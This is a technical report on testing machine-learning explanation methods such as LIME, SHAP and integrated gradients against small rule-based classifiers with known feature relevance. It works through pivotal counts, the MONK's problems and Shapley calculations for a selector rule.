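# Testing explanation methods on rule-based toy classifiers with known feature relevance

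## What the test is and why a known rule is needed

An explanation method reports which parts of an input a machine-learning model's decision depended on. Developers use such methods to find faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led a model to its diagnosis. For most models, nobody can check the report because nobody knows independently how the model reached its decision. One remedy is to try the method on a model whose decision rule the tester wrote. In a well-chosen rule, some inputs always matter, some matter only under a certain condition, and some never matter. The tester then checks whether the method tells them apart.

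### Classifiers and the kinds of explanation

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label, or a score for each possible label. A feature is one input variable, and an instance is one complete input, with a value for every feature. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with an example from the Titanic's passenger list. The features are sex, age group and ticket class, the label is survival, and the instance is an adult woman travelling third class. The classifier gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The explanation assigns a number to each of her three feature values. Being female raised her predicted chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

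An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a numerical score for one decision. It is local, meaning that it applies to a single instance and may differ for another. A global explanation gives one set of scores for the whole data set.

Methods compute attributions in different ways. LIME, for example, generates variants of the instance, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the instance. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

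Shapley-based methods, the best known of which is SHAP, use a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. They reveal the instance's feature values one at a time, record how much the classifier's expected output changes at each step, and average each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can appear. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression (1 OR 1) to show why the averaging is worth the extra computation. A cruder method hides one value at a time. The output stays 1 whichever value is hidden, so the method scores both values as irrelevant. The Shapley calculation starts from the expected output with both values hidden, which is 3/4. The expected output rises to 1 as soon as either value is revealed, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each value 1/8.

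Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, often multiplied by the feature's value. They need a model with usable derivatives, such as a neural network, and they can fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the attribution. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the instance x:

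IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the function above, with the baseline at 0, this gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Three other kinds of explanation don't use scores. Instance-wise feature selection picks a small set of features for each decision, typically by training a second model to find the few that are enough to predict the classifier's output. A rule explanation gives a condition on some of the features; when it holds, the classifier's output always or nearly always stays the same while the other features vary. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the instance that would have changed the output, which a method finds by searching nearby instances.

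### Why a real model is a poor testing ground

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "bird", and an explanation method produces a heat map of the pixels that supposedly determined the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a person looking at the map cannot tell from it whether the model and the method are working. If the map looks sensible, both may be working or both may have gone wrong. If it looks odd, it may accurately show that the model relies on unexpected pixels, or it may misrepresent a sound model.

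It is not clear that more measurements on the same model can show whether an explanation is correct. One common check is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the classifier's output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could drop for that reason alone. The check can also wrongly count against an explanation. In an example from *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023), LIME assigns high scores to the body of a bird, the tester removes the body, and the network still answers "bird". This result counts against LIME, although the fault may lie with the network. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem, and adds that comparing the explanation with the true importance scores of a black-box model would be contradictory, because if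 anyone could extract those scores, the model would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation.

In this report, a "correct" explanation is a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility. To judge its faithfulness, they would already need to understand the model.

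Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because a sensible-looking explanation signals a trustworthy answer, yet every highlight is false as an account of what the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending.

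Human-marked answer keys have the same weakness. An annotator who draws a box around the bird records where a person would look, but the model may be using the leaf behind it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that makes a slightly different distinction, between an accurate description of the model's decision and a sound argument for the right answer to the task. An explanation can give a sound argument for the right answer without accurately describing how the model reached its decision.

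In response, Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical checks and argued from axioms. One axiom requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. This is hard to dispute, but the axioms leave other questions open. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an instance of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Their claims that the axioms single out integrated gradients have not held up as first stated. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have published counterexamples, and they offer new sets of axioms. The zero-score axiom also covers only features that the function never uses, so it sets no specific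 requirement for a feature that the function uses for other instances but not for the one being explained.

### The running rule

If the tester knows the rule the model follows, a wrong explanation can only come from the explanation method. In its online catalogue of evaluation measures, DFKI, the German research centre whose staff wrote *Unifying VXAI*, classes a test as one of faithfulness if the answer key follows from how the data were made, and as one of plausibility if the key comes from human annotators.

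The example rule used from here on has four features, S, A, B and N, each either 0 or 1. If S = 1, the output is the value of A. Otherwise, it is the value of B. All 16 instances are equally likely, and eight rows cover them because N never affects the output.

| S | A | B | Output (for N = 0 and N = 1) | Feature that supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
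| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |

S, the selector, determines which other feature the rule uses. Informally, S is always relevant, but when A and B agree, changing S alone doesn't change the output, so whether S counts as always relevant depends on the definition of "relevant". A and B are sometimes relevant, and N is irrelevant.

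Take the instance S = 1, A = 1, B = 0, N = 0, where the output is 1. An attribution would assign a number to each of the four features. Instance-wise selection might return the set {S, A}. A rule explanation could read "S = 1 and A = 1, therefore 1", which holds whatever B and N are. Two counterfactuals each change a single feature. If A had been 0, the output would have been 0, and if S had been 0, the output would have come from B and would also have been 0. Anyone can quickly check these statements against the truth table.

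Suppose the correct explanation names S and whichever of A and B supplies the output. S and N are the easy features, because S is relevant and N irrelevant in every instance. A and B test a method more thoroughly, because their relevance changes between instances. A method that always answers {S, A} is right about S and N in all 16 instances, and about A and B in the eight where S = 1. It therefore gets 48 of 64 feature judgments right, or 75%, without considering the instance. Always answering {S, A, B} also gets 48. Averaging over the data does not help, since A and B each supply the output half the time and so receive equal relevance. A method can do better on A and B only by using the value of S in the given instance.

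Many synthetic data sets do not test methods in this way. Akhavan Rahnama examines four popular ones and finds that three use the same labelling formula for every instance. The fourth, Switch, is built like the running rule. Its first feature is drawn from one of two bell curves, centred at 3 and −3. If it comes from the curve centred at 3, features 2 to 5 determine the label. If it comes from the other curve, features 6 to 9 do.

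Besides knowing the rule, the tester has to know that the model follows it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a logistic regression on data whose label was 1 when an odd number of the first three features were 1. Logistic regression cannot represent that rule, and their method showed that no feature value had much influence on the model's prediction. This explanation described the model correctly, but it would be marked wrong if judged against the rule. DFKI identifies the usual assumption that a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended features. With a rule as small as the running example, the tester can instead check whether the model follows the rule by comparing its output with the table for all 16 instances.

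### Origins, and the order of work

Rule-based test data are older than the explanation methods they are now used to test. In the 1990s researchers used them to test feature selection, the choice of which variables to give a learning algorithm. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, built a data set on the rule (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1), then added one random feature and one that matched the label 75% of the time without being part of the rule. Standard decision-tree learners split on this correlated feature first. The same paper also used the Monk's problems, a group of small logical rules that Thrun and colleagues had published in 1991. Belanche later scored selection algorithms by how closely their choice matched the known best set. Tests of explanations for single decisions followed from about 2008. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used eight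 synthetic data sets "designed specifically for testing explanation methods", including exclusive-or problems, disjunctions and one set with only irrelevant features. They trace these to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and to Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*.

Building such a test today involves five steps, and the order matters because each one fixes something that the next relies on.

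1. Write the rule, and sort its features into always relevant, sometimes relevant and irrelevant under a stated definition.
2. Decide, for each instance, which explanation counts as correct. This has to come before anyone runs a method, or the answer key will drift towards the output of a favourite one.
3. Choose the inputs: which instances to include, how often, and whether the features are independent of one another.
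4. Obtain a model that follows the rule, by training or by setting its weights by hand, and verify that it does.
5. Score the explanations against the answer key, alongside controls such as the lazy method that always answers {S, A}.

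## Writing the rule and sorting its features

### Counting pivotal instances

A tester can sort the features of a small rule mechanically. The tester writes the rule, lists its output for every instance, and counts, for each feature, the instances at which changing that feature alone can change the output. The feature is pivotal at those instances. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, treats a function of two-valued inputs as a vote between two candidates, where a voter is pivotal if switching that one vote changes the winner. The share of instances at which this happens is the voter's influence. For a feature of a rule, "pivotal frequency" is a plainer name for the same number.

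The running rule outputs A if S = 1 and B otherwise. The 16 instances form eight pairs that differ only in S, and the two outputs in each pair are the values of A and B. Those values differ in four of the pairs, so S is pivotal at 8 of the 16 instances. A is pivotal at the 8 instances where S = 1, and B is pivotal at the 8 where S = 0. N is never pivotal.

A feature is irrelevant if its pivotal frequency is 0, sometimes relevant if it is between 0 and 1, and always relevant in the strict sense if it is 1. The running rule has no always relevant feature. S has the same frequency as A and B, although it looked like the one feature that always matters.

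These classes depend only on the rule and on which instances can occur. The frequencies also depend on how likely each instance is, and those given here are for equally likely instances.

Irrelevance is the least controversial class. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) calls a feature useful if it is pivotal at one or more instances. It proves that the useful features are exactly those that belong, at some instance, to a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any value is removed. If a feature is removed from such a set, some other instance matches the remaining values but has a different output. Giving the feature its original value in that instance completes the set and restores the original output, so the feature is pivotal there. The tester can therefore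 label N irrelevant before deciding what counts as a correct explanation.

Reading the rule is not a safe substitute for counting. Features missing from the rule are certainly irrelevant, but features that appear in it can be irrelevant too. *Propositional Independence* (2011) gives the formula a AND (NOT b) AND (a OR c), in which c makes no difference because (a OR c) is true whenever a is. A network can also use irrelevant features in its arithmetic. In *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small test models for attribution methods, one model has features that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot change the predicted probabilities.

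### Two senses of "always relevant"

Few rules have a feature that is always relevant in the strict sense. If a binary feature x is pivotal at every instance of a rule with two possible outputs, the rule must be x XOR g, where g is a function of the other features. (XOR, or exclusive or, is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) To prove this, let f be the rule and y the values of the other features.

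1. Since x is pivotal everywhere, f(1, y) ≠ f(0, y) for every y.
2. The output is either 0 or 1, so f(1, y) = 1 − f(0, y).
3. Let g(y) = f(0, y). Then f(0, y) = g(y), which is 0 XOR g(y), and f(1, y) = 1 − g(y), which is 1 XOR g(y).
4. So f(x, y) = x XOR g(y) for both values of x.

The converse also holds, because flipping x in x XOR g(y) always flips the output.

A selector that switches features on or off cannot be always relevant in the strict sense. In a rule of the form "if S = 1 use g, otherwise use h", S is pivotal exactly where g and h disagree, so it is pivotal everywhere only if h is the negation of g. Both branches then depend on the same features, and S no longer switches any of them on or off.

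A plain AND gate also fails to make a feature relevant in every instance. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant is an adult and earns more than a set amount. Age makes no difference for an applicant who earns too little, even though no minor ever gets a loan. In general, the gate G in "G AND h" is pivotal only where h = 1, which is half the instances for G AND A and three quarters for G AND (A OR B).

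A tester who wants a strictly always relevant feature can add one to the running rule: T XOR (if S = 1 then A, otherwise B). T is pivotal at every instance, while S, A and B are each still pivotal with frequency 1/2. More generally, Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* that XORing a rule with something that does not involve a feature leaves that feature's importance unchanged, for any importance measure that depends only on where the feature is pivotal. The new rule has all three classes of feature, but it is harder to learn. If T is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the rest, the label is 1 half the time whatever S, A and B are, and no single feature correlates with it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's logistic regression failed on a rule of this kind.

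In a weaker sense, a feature is "always relevant" if it lies on every path from the first test to an output when the written rule is treated as a tree of tests. In the running rule, every path tests S and then either A or B, so S qualifies but A and B do not.

One truth table can have several trees, and they can differ in which features lie on every path. For example, the running rule can also be written as a tree that tests A and B first, outputs their shared value if they agree, and tests S only if they differ. All 16 outputs stay the same, but A and B now lie on every path and S does not. Requiring a feature to lie on every path of every possible tree doesn't help, because this is equivalent to the strict sense. If a feature is not pivotal for some input, a tree that tests all the other features first can stop on that input without testing it.

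The weaker sense therefore describes a procedure for computing the output, which the truth table alone does not determine. It is still useful, because an explanation is supposed to describe how a model reaches its decision. But the tester has to state the order of the tests along with the classes, and a model with the right outputs may not use that order.

| Feature | Pivotal when | Instances | Strict sense | Weaker sense, with S tested first |
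|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A and B differ | 8 of 16 | Sometimes relevant | Always relevant |
| A | S = 1 | 8 of 16 | Sometimes relevant | Sometimes relevant |
| B | S = 0 | 8 of 16 | Sometimes relevant | Sometimes relevant |
| N | Never | 0 of 16 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Blame, a measure introduced by Chockler and Halpern and described by Harder and colleagues, can separate S from A and B without relying on the order of the tests. It gives a feature partial credit for being close to pivotal. A feature scores 1 where it is pivotal. Elsewhere it scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that must change, while the output stays the same, to make it pivotal. If no such change exists, it scores 0. When A and B agree, changing whichever of them is not in use makes S pivotal, so S scores 1/2 at those instances and 3/4 on average. A scores 0 at the four instances where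 S = 0 and A differs from B, and averages 5/8, as does B. Blame therefore ranks S first, but does not put it in a separate category.

### What each rule shape produces

The table gives pivotal frequencies for common shapes, with binary, independent and equally likely features.

| Shape | Pivotal frequency | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one feature | 1 for that feature, 0 for the rest | One strictly always relevant, the rest irrelevant |
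| AND or OR of n features (n ≥ 2) | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ each | All sometimes relevant |
| XOR of n features | 1 each | All strictly always relevant |
| If S then A, otherwise B | 1/2 each | S always relevant in the weaker sense, A and B sometimes |
| Decision list testing one new feature per line | At most 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ for the feature on line k | First feature always relevant in the weaker sense, later ones at most sometimes |
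| Majority of n features (n odd, n ≥ 3) | Chance that the other n − 1 split evenly | All sometimes relevant |

AND and OR are easy to write, but they become poor tests as the number of features grows. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) gives the frequency with which a feature is pivotal in OR, and swapping 0 and 1 gives the same figure for AND. In an AND of ten features, each feature is pivotal at 1 instance in 512, so 1,000 random instances should include about two where a given feature matters. The output is also almost always 0, so a model that always outputs 0 would look accurate. XOR has the opposite problem, because every feature matters at every instance. It therefore can't test whether an explanation method detects when a feature doesn't matter.

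If-then-else rules are the natural choice for sometimes relevant features, but the contents of the branches strongly affect how often each feature is pivotal. Harder and colleagues prove a chain rule for features that appear only inside one self-contained part of a rule. Such a feature changes the output exactly when it changes that part and the part changes the output. If the features are independent, the two frequencies multiply. For example, if A1 AND A2 replaces A in the running rule, A1 is pivotal in the AND half the time and the AND is pivotal in the rule half the time, so A1's overall frequency is 1/4. With a three-feature AND in each branch, the frequency of every branch feature falls to 1/8. The frequency of S falls to 7/32, because both branches usually output 0 and it rarely matters which one is active. Two-feature XORs in the branches keep every frequency at 1/2.

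Lee and colleagues include a similar numerical rule, in which a 0/1 feature determines which of two weights applies to a continuous feature. If both weights are non-zero, the continuous feature matters in both settings, but by different amounts. The tester has to set one weight to zero to make the continuous feature relevant in only one setting. Their package can also build a network for any formula made of AND, OR and NOT, but it supplies reference scores for plain AND and plain OR, not for arbitrary formulas. Pivotal counts can sort the features of any formula small enough to enumerate, but they are not attributions, so they can't replace the missing reference scores.

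A decision list is a chain of "if … else if …" lines, in which the first condition that holds determines the output. A feature tested for the first time on line k can matter only if the lines above it have not already fired, which is why the bound in the table halves with each line. Conditions that share features behave differently. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use this list:

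- if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, output 1
- else if x1 = 1 and x4 = 1, output 1
- else if x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, output 1
- else output 0

Counting gives a frequency of 1/2 for x1 and x4, and 1/4 for x2 and x3. Swapping x1 with x4 and x2 with x3 leaves the function unchanged, so x1 and x4 play the same role in it. But evaluating the list from the top always tests x1 and can skip x4 when the first line fires. In the weaker sense, x1 is therefore always relevant and x4 is not, only because of the order of the lines.

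Threshold rules add up features and compare the total with a cut-off. A second example from Huang and colleagues outputs 1 if at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and has a fourth feature that it never uses. Flipping any one of the first three features changes the output for 1/2 of inputs, and flipping the fourth never changes it. O'Donnell gives the general formula for a majority rule over n features, where n is odd. Flipping a feature changes the output when the others split evenly between 0 and 1, and the fraction of inputs where this happens is C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2)/2ⁿ⁻¹, or roughly √(2/(πn)). That fraction is 3/8 for five features and about 1/4 for eleven, so it declines much more slowly than it does for AND.

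Harder and colleagues show that when features have different weights, a feature with a larger absolute weight is never less important than one with a smaller absolute weight. It may not be more important, though, and a feature with a non-zero weight may not matter at all. In the rule 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 ≥ 4, x3 is irrelevant because adding 1 to the total from the other two features never changes whether it reaches 4.

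### The MONK's problems

The Monk's problems, an established set of rules that John and colleagues borrowed to test feature selection, illustrate the classes. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) used them in *The MONK's Problems* to compare learning algorithms at a summer school. The instances are imaginary robots with six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether the robot is smiling, what it is holding, jacket colour, and whether it wears a tie. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992) codes these as a1 to a6, with 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values, which makes 432 possible robots.

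In MONK-1, a robot is positive if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red (a1 = a2 or a5 = 1). Half the robots are positive. Since most attributes have more than two values, an attribute counts as pivotal for a robot if changing it to at least one other value would change the label. Of the 432 robots, 108 have red jackets and are positive whatever their shape. Head and body shape are both pivotal for the other 324, because changing either one can create or remove a match. The jacket is pivotal for the 288 robots whose head and body shapes differ. Smiling, holding and tie are never pivotal. MONK-1 therefore has three sometimes relevant attributes, three irrelevant ones and none that is always relevant.

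The OR keeps head and body shape from being relevant for every robot. Without the jacket condition, the rule would be a1 = a2, and both features would always be pivotal, because with three shapes to choose from, some change of head or body shape can always make or break the match. This simpler rule is not an XOR, so it also shows that the XOR proof, which covers only binary features, does not extend to features with more values.

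The weaker sense is undefined for MONK-1 until someone chooses the order in which to test the features. Every path includes the jacket if it is tested first, or both shapes if they are tested first.

Doing the same count for the other two problems gives these totals out of 432.

| Attribute | MONK-1 | MONK-2 | MONK-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, head shape | 324 | 273 | 0 |
| a2, body shape | 324 | 273 | 288 |
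| a3, smiling | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| a4, holding | 0 | 273 | 36 |
| a5, jacket colour | 288 | 264 | 336 |
| a6, tie | 0 | 284 | 0 |

A robot is positive in MONK-2 if exactly two of its six attributes have their first listed value. Every attribute is sometimes relevant, so the problem cannot be used to test whether a method ignores irrelevant features. MONK-2 is also hard to learn. Thrun and colleagues compare it to parity. ID3, a standard decision-tree learner, labelled 67.9% of the robots correctly, compared with 98.6% on MONK-1.

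In MONK-3 a robot is positive if it has a green jacket and a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. What the robot is holding matters in only 36 cases, so a small random sample would barely test that feature.

The pivotal count can exaggerate the influence of features with many values. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* defines influence by drawing a fresh random value for the feature instead of flipping it. In MONK-1, a fresh value changes the label with probability 1/3 for head shape and 1/4 for jacket colour. If jackets came in 100 equally likely colours, the jacket would still be pivotal for two thirds of the robots, but a fresh colour would change the label only about 1.3% of the time. Binary features avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them in a first test.

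### How large to make the rule

A laptop can enumerate all of the instances for a rule with 20 binary features, about a million, in seconds or minutes, but with 40 features there are about a trillion. Only the features the rule mentions count towards these totals, because the tester already knows the others are irrelevant.

Adding irrelevant features therefore takes no extra work at this stage, and a few of them make guessing harder. When the correct answer is two features out of four, as in the running rule, a random pair is right one time in six. With 20 features it is right one time in 190. But irrelevant features also inflate the score of a method that gives the same answer every time. A method that always answers {S, A} gets 75% of its feature judgments right in the running rule, and would get 95% right if 16 more irrelevant features joined N. A reasonable starting point is as many irrelevant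 features as relevant ones, as in MONK-1, or a few times as many. They should also be independent of the relevant features, since a copy of A is redundant rather than irrelevant and raises separate problems.

Each sometimes relevant feature should probably matter in at least 1/8 of instances. A random sample of 1,000 instances will then contain at least about 125 in which the feature matters, enough to compare with those in which it doesn't.

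### Rules too large to enumerate

For a larger rule, the tester can draw random instances, change one feature in each, and count how often the output changes. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of a frequency near 1/2 is half a percentage point. A single output change proves that the feature is relevant. If the output never changes, the feature may still be relevant, however many instances were drawn. After 10,000 draws without a change, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the frequency is below about 3 in 10,000. In an AND of 20 features, changing a given feature changes the output for only 1 instance in 524,288, so all 20 would probably look irrelevant after 10,000 draws.

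A logic solver can determine whether a feature x is relevant. The tester writes two copies of the rule, one with x = 1 and the other with x = 0, keeps all other features shared between them, and has the solver search for an instance at which the outputs differ. Harder and colleagues call the XOR of the two copies the Boolean derivative of the rule. For x OR y, the derivative is NOT y, so x matters only when y = 0. If the solver finds an instance, x is relevant, and anyone can check the example by hand. If the solver proves that there is none, x is irrelevant. To test for relevance in the strict sense, the tester instead has the solver search for an instance at which the two copies agree; if none exists, x is always relevant. A model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions, can compute exactly how often the derivative is true.

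How long it takes to sort the features depends heavily on the form of the rule. Capdevielle and Cifuentes link checking whether a feature is irrelevant to checking whether two rules are equivalent. They conclude that checking irrelevance is tractable for decision trees and for ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test features in a fixed order. For rules written as an OR of ANDs, it is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. (Their paper calls usefulness coNP-complete, but the label fits irrelevance, because a single instance is enough to show that a feature is useful, which puts usefulness in NP.) Counting pivotal instances takes two calls to a model counter, and for a binary decision tree the time grows with the square of the tree's size. For Boolean functions in general, Harder and colleagues note that computing influence is #P-complete, which makes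 it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

A tester can easily check whether a feature is pivotal at a single instance, even for a neural network, by running the model once for each value the feature can take. Deciding whether the feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set for that instance can be much harder. Huang and colleagues report that this takes polynomial time for decision trees. It is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the output, and harder still for an OR of ANDs. Their algorithms use a logic solver for the search. Writing the rule as a decision tree avoids most of this difficulty.

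## Deciding the correct explanation of a single decision

The classes of always relevant, sometimes relevant and irrelevant features describe a rule over all its instances. An explanation method explains one instance at a time, so the tester also needs a reference explanation for each instance, which the test will count as correct. In the running rule, the output is A if S = 1 and B otherwise. Two people who agree on all 16 outputs can still disagree about why a particular output is 1, and at least four answers are defensible.

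### Four candidates

The most literal correct explanation of a decision is the executed path, meaning the features that the rule reads to produce the output. If the rule tests S first, it reads S and A when S = 1, and S and B when S = 0. The earlier example used this reference, with S and whichever of A and B supplies the output as the correct explanation. The path depends on the order of the tests. When A and B are both 1, an equivalent tree that tests A and B first never reads S.

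Another answer is the set of features that are pivotal at the instance. The truth table alone determines this set, so the order of the tests does not matter.

A tester can also look for sufficient sets of features, whose values at an instance fix the output whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. An instance can have several minimal sufficient sets, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use them in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* to label the features. A feature is necessary at an instance if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set there, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. These labels apply to one instance only. For example, B is a sometimes relevant feature of the running rule but is irrelevant at some instances.

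The necessary features are exactly the pivotal ones. If changing a feature alone can change the output, no set without that feature is sufficient, so every minimal sufficient set contains it. Conversely, if changing it alone never changes the output, all the other features together are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient set without it. The pivotal reference is therefore the stricter of the two, because it includes only the features that appear in every sufficient set.

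The features tested along a decision tree's executed path are always a sufficient set, because any instance with the same values for those features gets the same output, but the set may not be minimal.

Shapley values answer a different kind of question, namely how much each feature contributed. For feature i of n, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_K [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ]

The sum runs over every set K of features that does not contain i. The term v(K) is the expected output when the features in K have the instance's values and the other features vary at random. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i is also set to the instance's value. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in K come before i. The features' scores add up to the output for the instance minus the average output. When features are correlated,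 v(K) has more than one reasonable definition, a problem that comes from the choice of inputs.

### Two instances of the running rule

In the first instance, S = 1, A = 1 and B = 0, and the output is 1. The rule reads S and A, and the earlier counterfactuals showed that these are also the pivotal features. Fixing S = 1 and A = 1 guarantees the output, and no other minimal set does, so {S, A} is the correct explanation under all three references.

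Changing B to 1 leaves the output at 1. The rule still reads S and A, but only A is still pivotal, because flipping S would make the rule return B, which is also 1. There are now two minimal sufficient sets, {S, A} and {A, B}. The second is sufficient because the output must be 1 when both branches contain a 1. A is therefore necessary at this instance, and S and B are both relevant, even though the rule never reads B.

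To compute the Shapley values, the tester needs the expected output for each set of revealed features. The tester can leave feature N out because revealing it never changes the expected output, so its score is 0.

| Features revealed | Expected output at S = 1, A = 1, B = 0 | Expected output at S = 1, A = 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 3/4 |
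| S and A | 1 | 1 |
| S and B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 1 |
| S, A and B | 1 | 1 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when the feature comes first, 1/6 when one particular feature comes before it, and 1/3 when it comes last. At the first instance, with the terms in the order "first, after one feature, after the other, last", this gives:

- S: 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/4
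- A: 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/2 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 3/8
- B: 1/3 · (−1/4) + 1/6 · 0 + 1/6 · (−1/4) + 1/3 · 0 = −1/8

The scores add up to 1/2, the difference between this output (1) and the average output (1/2). B gets a negative score even though changing B could not have changed this output, because learning that B = 0 before learning S lowers the expected output.

At the second instance, the same sums give 0 for S, 3/8 for A and 1/8 for B. S scores 0 because two effects cancel. Revealing S after A raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and revealing S after B lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2.

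| Reference | S = 1, A = 1, B = 0 | S = 1, A = 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Executed path, S tested first | {S, A} | {S, A} |
| Pivotal features | {S, A} | {A} |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {S, A} | {S, A} and {A, B} |
| Shapley values | S 1/4, A 3/8, B −1/8 | S 0, A 3/8, B 1/8 |

Every other instance is equivalent by symmetry to one of these two. Flipping both A and B flips the output and reverses the signs of the scores, and changing S exchanges the roles of A and B. The references that are sets of features therefore agree at the eight instances where A and B differ and disagree at the other eight.

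The selector S has an absolute Shapley value of 1/4 at half the instances and 0 at the other half, so its average is 1/8. A and B each average 1/4, because each has an absolute value of 3/8 when S selects it and 1/8 when S doesn't. A developer who ranked features by average absolute Shapley value would therefore rank S below the two features it selects between, even with no arithmetic mistakes. S gets credit only in combination with A or B, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value S takes.

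### Average influence and sufficiency

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows the same split in an imaginary model that scores film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. The word "nice" is sufficient for that score, and it is the only minimal sufficient set. For the Shapley values, hiding a word means deleting it from the review. If "nice" is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. If "good" is added first, it raises the score to 0.6 and "nice" adds 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good".

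A second review calls the film "nice" and then "very good", and it scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". So "nice" gets about three times the credit of "very", even though "nice" is not in the sufficient set. This is because "very" has no effect on the score without "good", while "nice" is worth 0.7 on its own.

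Camburu and colleagues count both explanations as true. Shapley values come from a theory about sharing a gain fairly among players who might have formed any coalition, so they average a feature's effect over a neighbourhood of altered instances. A minimal sufficient set applies to the unaltered instance and includes only the features that are crucial when all the others are present. Both approaches select the same words for a review that contains just one of the three phrases, which may be why people overlook the difference.

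Each kind of explanation also leaves something out. The scores of 0.4 and 0.3 alone don't show whether the decision required both words or whether one was redundant. The minimal sufficient set does show this, but it can hide features that cancel out. In another example, a model adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste. The review calls the appearance "amazing", the smell "good" and the taste "bad", so smell and taste cancel exactly. The minimal sufficient set is "amazing" and "appearance", which doesn't show that the model also counted smell and taste. The Shapley values include both, but they give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, which suggests that smell mattered more even though the rule treats all the aspects equally.

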